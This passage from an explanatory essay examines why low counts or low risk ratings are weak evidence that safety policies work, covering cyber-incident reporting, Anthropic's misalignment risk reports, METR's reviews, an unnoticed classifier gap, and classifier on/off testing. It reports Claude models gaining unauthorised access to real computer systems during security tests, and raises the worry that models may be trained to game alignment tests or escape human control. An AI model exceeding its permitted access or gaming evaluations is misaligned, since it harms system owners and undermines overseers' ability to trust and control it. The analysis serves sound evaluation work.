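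Neither count shows whether the regulations prevented any attacks. The NCSC's 89 serious incidents were up from 62 the year before, a rise of 2.2 standard deviations, which is more than chance would usually produce if the incidents were independent. The following year, its total caseload was almost unchanged, at 429 compared with 430, while incidents in the most serious category rose from 12 to 18. That rise is only 1.1 standard deviations and could easily be chance. Attackers may have become more active over the period, or victims more willing to ask for help.

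A reporting rule can make safety appear to get worse when it has improved. Ali and Hicks cite an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public. Suppose the actual number of incidents fell from 1,000 to 800 while the share made public rose from 3% to 5%. The number of public incidents would rise from 30 to 40. Researchers who use reports to measure outcomes therefore need an independent estimate of how many incidents go unreported, for example from an anonymous survey of the same organisations.

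The chemical-industry studies still come closest to testing both a revised voluntary programme and its effect on harm, and they found no significant effect.

### Why low AI risk may not be due to a policy

The catastrophes that AI companies want their safety frameworks to prevent have not happened, so there are no counts to compare. The companies and their reviewers estimate the risk instead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Its argument combines claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do serious harm unnoticed), that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from it.

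The research organisation METR reviewed this argument in October. Its best guess was that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was indeed low, but it attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

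METR describes the review as relatively lightweight. The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so Jurkovic and colleagues could more easily find weaknesses in Anthropic's argument than measure the risk themselves. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

Their reason for agreeing matters a great deal to anyone who wants to credit a policy with safety. Take some invented numbers. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe. If it is, there is a 10% chance that it tries, and the safeguards stop half of all attempts:

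With safeguards: 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005%

Without safeguards: 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.01%

An assessor would call the risk low either way. If the chance that the model is capable rose to one in two, the risk would be 2.5% with safeguards and 5% without them. The safeguards would matter far more than before, even though they would be no more effective. A company that had relied on the earlier low rating would be in trouble.

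A low rating in July 2026 is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy kept anyone safe, or that the February rewrite did no harm. A worse rating is similarly weak evidence of harm. Anthropic's rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" between its first and second risk reports, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but more capable models could explain that increase even if every safeguard had improved.

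In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had also agreed that risk was low, partly because the Claude Opus 4 models had limited capabilities. In its May review of Anthropic's first full risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about the danger from automating AI research. METR had much fuller access to non-public data for its November review of the same subject, and again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. A reviewer can accept a company's conclusion while finding its argument inadequate, so an evaluator should record the two judgements separately.

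The blog post also reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed at the time, in the classifiers meant to block help with known chemical and biological weapons. If nobody exploited the gap, the absence of harm during those months cannot be attributed to the classifiers. An evaluator who knew only that the company had promised classifiers and that no attack had followed might well have concluded that the classifiers had prevented one.

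Less severe incidents do occur, but they are few and hard to count. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of its Claude models' work, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which the models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

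The number of incidents rose from three to four because Anthropic looked harder, not because its models became more dangerous. The four incidents weren't independent, because they all happened in tests that the same outside partner had built and that a configuration error had connected to the open internet. The models were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions, so the incidents can't be used to judge how well those safeguards work.

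Better measures would help, but Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

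Some safeguards are easier to assess than the overall risk. A company could give independent testers the same model with its classifiers on and off, and have them make the same attempts to get dangerous help from each version. The difference in success rates would show how much protection the classifiers add under test conditions, and repeating the test after each policy revision would show whether that protection had increased. An evaluator would still need evidence that the company improved the classifiers because of the policy.
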